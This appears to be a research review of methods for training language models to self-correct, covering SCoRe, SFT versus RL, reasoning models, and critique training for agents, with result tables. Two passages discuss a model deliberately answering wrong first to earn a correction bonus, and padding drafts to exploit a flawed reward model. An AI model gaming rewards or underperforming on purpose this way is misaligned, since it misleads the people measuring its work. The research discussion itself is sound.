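Showing that a model can correct itself requires the same model to answer and correct, rather than a separate corrector. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained one model to do both. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition problems from MATH twice, with an instruction in between to fix any error. They then tried two kinds of SFT on the resulting traces. One used only traces in which the second attempt had fixed the first. The other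 paired wrong first answers with right ones, much as Welleck and colleagues had done. The table shows the results for both kinds of SFT and for two kinds of RL, as percentages of all 500 test problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
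| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SFT on wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right–right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RL on a single attempt | 61.8 | 59.4 | – | – |
| SCoRe (two-stage RL) | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The best SFT version gained 1.8 points between attempts. SFT mostly stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones and barely increased the number of wrong answers it fixed. Adding examples of right answers, which had helped on BoolQ, made one version stop correcting its answers altogether.

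Kumar and colleagues traced this to two causes. The first is distribution mismatch. As SFT went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new answers. In code, where the contrast is sharper, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of another model's faulty programs after SFT on pairs, nearly the same as the 60.6% after the team's RL method. On its own programs, the SFT version lost 1.8 points between attempts, while the RL version gained 12.2.

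The second cause is that the fine-tuned models learned to barely edit, often returning their first answer unchanged. Ordinary RL on the model's own attempts removes the mismatch, but this behavior came back. On the training problems, a model can get full reward either by learning to improve its answer or by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer, and the second strategy is easier to learn.

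Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns reward only for its second attempt, with a strong penalty if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. It can't raise its reward by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to change it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

total reward = r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

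where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Without the bonus, fixing a wrong answer and ruining a right one both earn 1. If α is 2, fixing an answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 2, and ruining one earns −1.

This bonus could in principle teach the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose, because a corrected answer earns more reward than one that was right the first time. There is no sign that this happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. Removing the bonus reduced the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.6, and removing the first stage reduced it to 2.2.

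SCoRe raised both the share of right answers the model kept, from 70% to 97.7%, and the share of wrong answers it fixed, from about 10% to 14.5%. Prompts generally fail to raise both at once. The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points is less informative, because it compares SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points with the untrained model's loss of 11.2. A fairer comparison is with RL on a single attempt, which reached 61.8% on the first try. SCoRe's final answers were 2.6 points better, a difference of 13 problems.

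With 32 samples per problem, using half for first answers and half for corrections of them raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 points for majority voting among independent answers.

### Do human-written revisions carry the same risk?

Kumar and colleagues trained only on text from models, so applying their findings to human revisions is an inference. The same mismatch should occur with human feedback, because people write their criticism about older answers than the ones the model now gives. OpenAI reduced the problem in 2022 by collecting data in rounds. NVIDIA avoided part of it by using a separate edit model, since training an editor doesn't change the answers it receives.

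The second failure has already occurred with human edits, since NVIDIA's edit model often returned responses unchanged until RL cured it.

Human feedback does have the advantage of explaining what was wrong with an answer. The traces in Kumar and colleagues' experiments showed only a wrong answer and a right one, so the model had to work out what to change and why. A critique should make it easier to learn a targeted edit, but when the model is in use, it has to write that critique itself.

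### What a few thousand examples teach

SFT is much cheaper than RL, and some results suggest a small set of examples is enough. Training on Tsui's 5,306 examples cut the gap between how well the model corrected a user's errors and how well it corrected its own by 76.0%. The examples came from Mixture-of-Thoughts, a collection of working written by reasoning models, and nobody wrote corrections for it by hand. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, yet the gap shrank on maths problems, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of reconsidering.

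The same paper compares the model trained on 5,306 examples with one of the same size and family that DeepSeek trained on 600,000 examples of working. Averaged over three tests, the remaining gap was 22% for the first and 21% for DeepSeek's. But when an error was planted in a model's own half-finished solution to a grade-school problem, DeepSeek's model still reached the right answer 59.9% of the time, compared with 36.3% for the other. The gap measures only whether a model treats its own errors like a user's, so a model can close it and still be poor at fixing either.

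McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, distinguished attempts at self-correction from successful ones. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations as it generates text, which can push it off topic. Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B began to describe body positions when asked to explain probability, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B rarely did this, so the team fine-tuned it on examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that start off topic, admit the error and give a proper answer. They computed the loss only on the correction so that the model wouldn't learn to go off topic.

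The model tried to correct itself more often when the training data contained more of these examples, but the share of attempts that improved the answer stayed flat. Steering continued during the correction, which may have limited the success rate regardless of what the model had learned. When Llama 3.3 70B continued an off-topic opening without steering, about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. McKenzie and colleagues also tried only one training recipe.

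An experiment without steering supports the same conclusion. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used about 6,000 maths problems, each with two solutions by Qwen3-8B, one that corrected a wrong answer along the way and one that was right throughout. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on mixtures in which the share of corrective solutions ranged from 0% to 100%. The chance of a right answer following a wrong one stayed at about 5% for Llama and 4% for Qwen, whatever the mixture.

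Training a model on its own corrections can also improve its first answers more than its ability to correct them. In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) used 500 factual questions and kept the corrections that contained the reference answer. Their method, STaSC, trained Phi-3 Mini, a model with under 4 billion parameters, on those corrections alone. The share of first answers that were right still rose from 29.4% to 39.2%, while corrected answers reached 39.4%. Correction therefore added only 0.2 points when the trained model wrote the first answers, compared with eight points when the untrained model wrote them. For the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best corrected score was below the best first score.

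A small supervised set may be more useful as preparation for RL. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) built between 3,111 and 4,614 examples for each of three models. Each example contains up to three of the model's own wrong solutions, each followed by a check that rejects it, and then a right solution with a check that accepts it. Other language models wrote the checks, so the method uses some written feedback, but no human feedback. The loss covered the checks and the final solution but not the wrong solutions. The researchers then trained the models with RL on about 10,000 problems, with a reward of 1 if the last solution was right and −1 if not.

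The table gives average accuracy on seven maths tests. The last column is for SFT on the same number of long solutions from QwQ, a larger reasoning model.

| Model | Before | After SFT on checks and corrections | After RL as well | SFT on QwQ's solutions instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.4 | 58.4 |

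Training Qwen2.5-Math to correct mistakes raised its score by almost 24 points, but training it on QwQ's solutions raised it nearly as much. The model already had the mathematical ability, and either kind of training drew it out. Llama's results are more useful. SFT alone did not improve its score, and RL added 3.6 points. Ma and colleagues also measured corrections directly on Qwen2.5-Math and found that RL made it fix more wrong answers and spoil fewer right ones. SCoRe achieved both improvements too.

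The wording of the checks involved a trade-off between accepting right answers and catching wrong ones. Models asked to check a solution tended to solve the problem again and compare answers. For Qwen2.5-Math, these checks accepted 91% of right answers but caught only 57% of wrong ones. Checks that examined the solution without solving the problem again accepted 83% and caught 68%. Ma and colleagues used the second kind for training, because a model that solves a problem the same way twice is likely to repeat its mistake.

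### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, made many of these methods look unnecessary. Developers train such models with RL to reach correct answers, and the models learn to question their own steps in long written reasoning, without examples of criticism or a separate instruction to revise. The first answer a user sees may therefore already have been revised. Researchers began to ask whether this checking corrects errors, and whether a further round of revision improves the answer.

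Tsui found that reasoning models corrected errors planted in their own text as often, or nearly as often, as they corrected a user's errors. Prompting can achieve most of the same effect. DeepSeek V3 reached the right answer 56.7% of the time when its own text contained an error. Adding "Wait" raised this to 90.2%, and R1, the reasoning model built from V3, scored 90.8%.

Errors that models make unprompted are harder for them to correct. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and had another model mark each point where a trace reached a possible answer. Over 90% of the passages after the first possible answer only confirmed the previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. These later passages used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5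 percentage points.

A model that is usually right should confirm its answer most of the time, so this is weaker evidence against self-correction than it seems. A comparison of two models before and after RL is more informative. The accuracy of their first candidate answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later checking rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, so RL mainly made the models better at getting the answer right the first time.

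The method also misses errors that a model fixes before it reaches a possible answer, and later work suggests that most real correction happens then. *FoE* (2026) examined how Qwen3-8B handled errors in its reasoning. In its first solution, the model corrected most of them properly. In later solutions, 64.2% of its responses to errors were fake corrections, 31.1% were refusals to correct, and about 5% worked.

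A model struggles to correct itself partly because its own answer anchors the next one. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small code models and found that they often rewrote nearly the same program after seeing their first attempt. Asking them to explain what had gone wrong reduced near-identical rewrites by about a third. Even so, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 6.1 points lower with this reflection than when it tried again without seeing its earlier program. At 7 billion parameters the two methods tied, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

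Checking after the answer can also do harm. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), QwQ's extra checks corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong, mostly because the checks repeated the earlier reasoning. These are open models, many of them small, and stronger systems may do better, as some did in the 2026 tests by Stav and colleagues.

### Critiques for agents

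Although RL improves first answers so much, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Corrected Actions* that written criticism still helps to train agents, even where a program can score the result. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools. Theirs handled airline and retail customer service in one benchmark and bought products from a simulated online shop in another.

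Each agent first attempted the training tasks. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed every step and wrote a critique and the correct action for each wrong one. The full method keeps the mistake in the agent's context, adds a message that the step was wrong, and trains the agent to produce the critique and then the correct action. The table averages the success rates of four agents on both benchmarks.

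| Training on the wrong steps | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 |
| Right action, with the mistake removed | 51.2 |
| Right action, with the mistake left in | 52.5 |
| Critique only | 57.4 |
| Critique, then right action | 59.5 |

Training on critiques alone beat training on correct actions alone for every agent on both benchmarks, even though the agents trained on critiques were shown how to fix their wrong steps only as far as the critiques described it. The full method beat the usual approach in the second row by 8.4 points on average. Without one agent's 27-point gain in the online shop, the average is 5.6.

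As in the maths experiment on critique fine-tuning, learning to explain mistakes made the models less likely to make them. The finished agents do not criticise or revise their actions, however, so this is not self-correction. In a test with one small agent, the version given critique training before RL completed about 5 percentage points more of the unseen tasks than the version given RL alone. It matched the RL-only version's best result after about 60 of 300 steps.

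The critic had a large advantage over the agents because it could see the reference actions and the grading criteria. When it couldn't see them, the success rate of the three smaller agents fell by an average of 7.5 points. Gemma 4 31B even improved by learning from critiques of its own attempts, from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in the shop. It did this without a stronger teacher, but it still needed to see the answers when it acted as the critic.

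### Tasks that a program can't score

Every method above relies on a right answer, a test suite or a set of reference actions during training. A learned score can replace these, but it is easier to exploit. Welleck and colleagues also trained a corrector to make text less offensive, using toxicity scores from Perspective API, an automatic classifier. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 52.0% to 2.6%. The same classifier supplied both the training signal and the test result, so the test couldn't detect insults that the classifier missed.

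SCoRe's bonus would make a flawed score more dangerous because it rewards the increase in score from the first draft to the second. Suppose a reward model gives slightly higher scores to longer essays. The model being trained could then get the bonus by padding its second draft, and it would get a larger bonus if its first draft was short. Kumar and colleagues used exact checks for maths and code, where this can't happen.

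Letting the model judge its own work removes the need for an external score, but it brings back the original problem that models are poor judges of their own answers. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science benchmark, five models without extended reasoning improved 233 answers by revising them and made 342 worse. In 69.6% of the cases where revision made a right answer wrong, the model had flagged a mistake that wasn't there. Checking a solution in this field often takes nearly as much knowledge as producing one.

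The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Tools such as test suites and search engines let a model check its work against something outside itself, but only in fields where a reliable check exists. Elsewhere, a critic that shares the writer's blind spots will miss the same errors. If a model drafts a legal memo without knowing about a decisive case, rereading the memo won't reveal the omission, and neither will scoring it on how lawyerly it sounds. A search might find the case, but someone who knows the law still has to judge whether it decides the matter.
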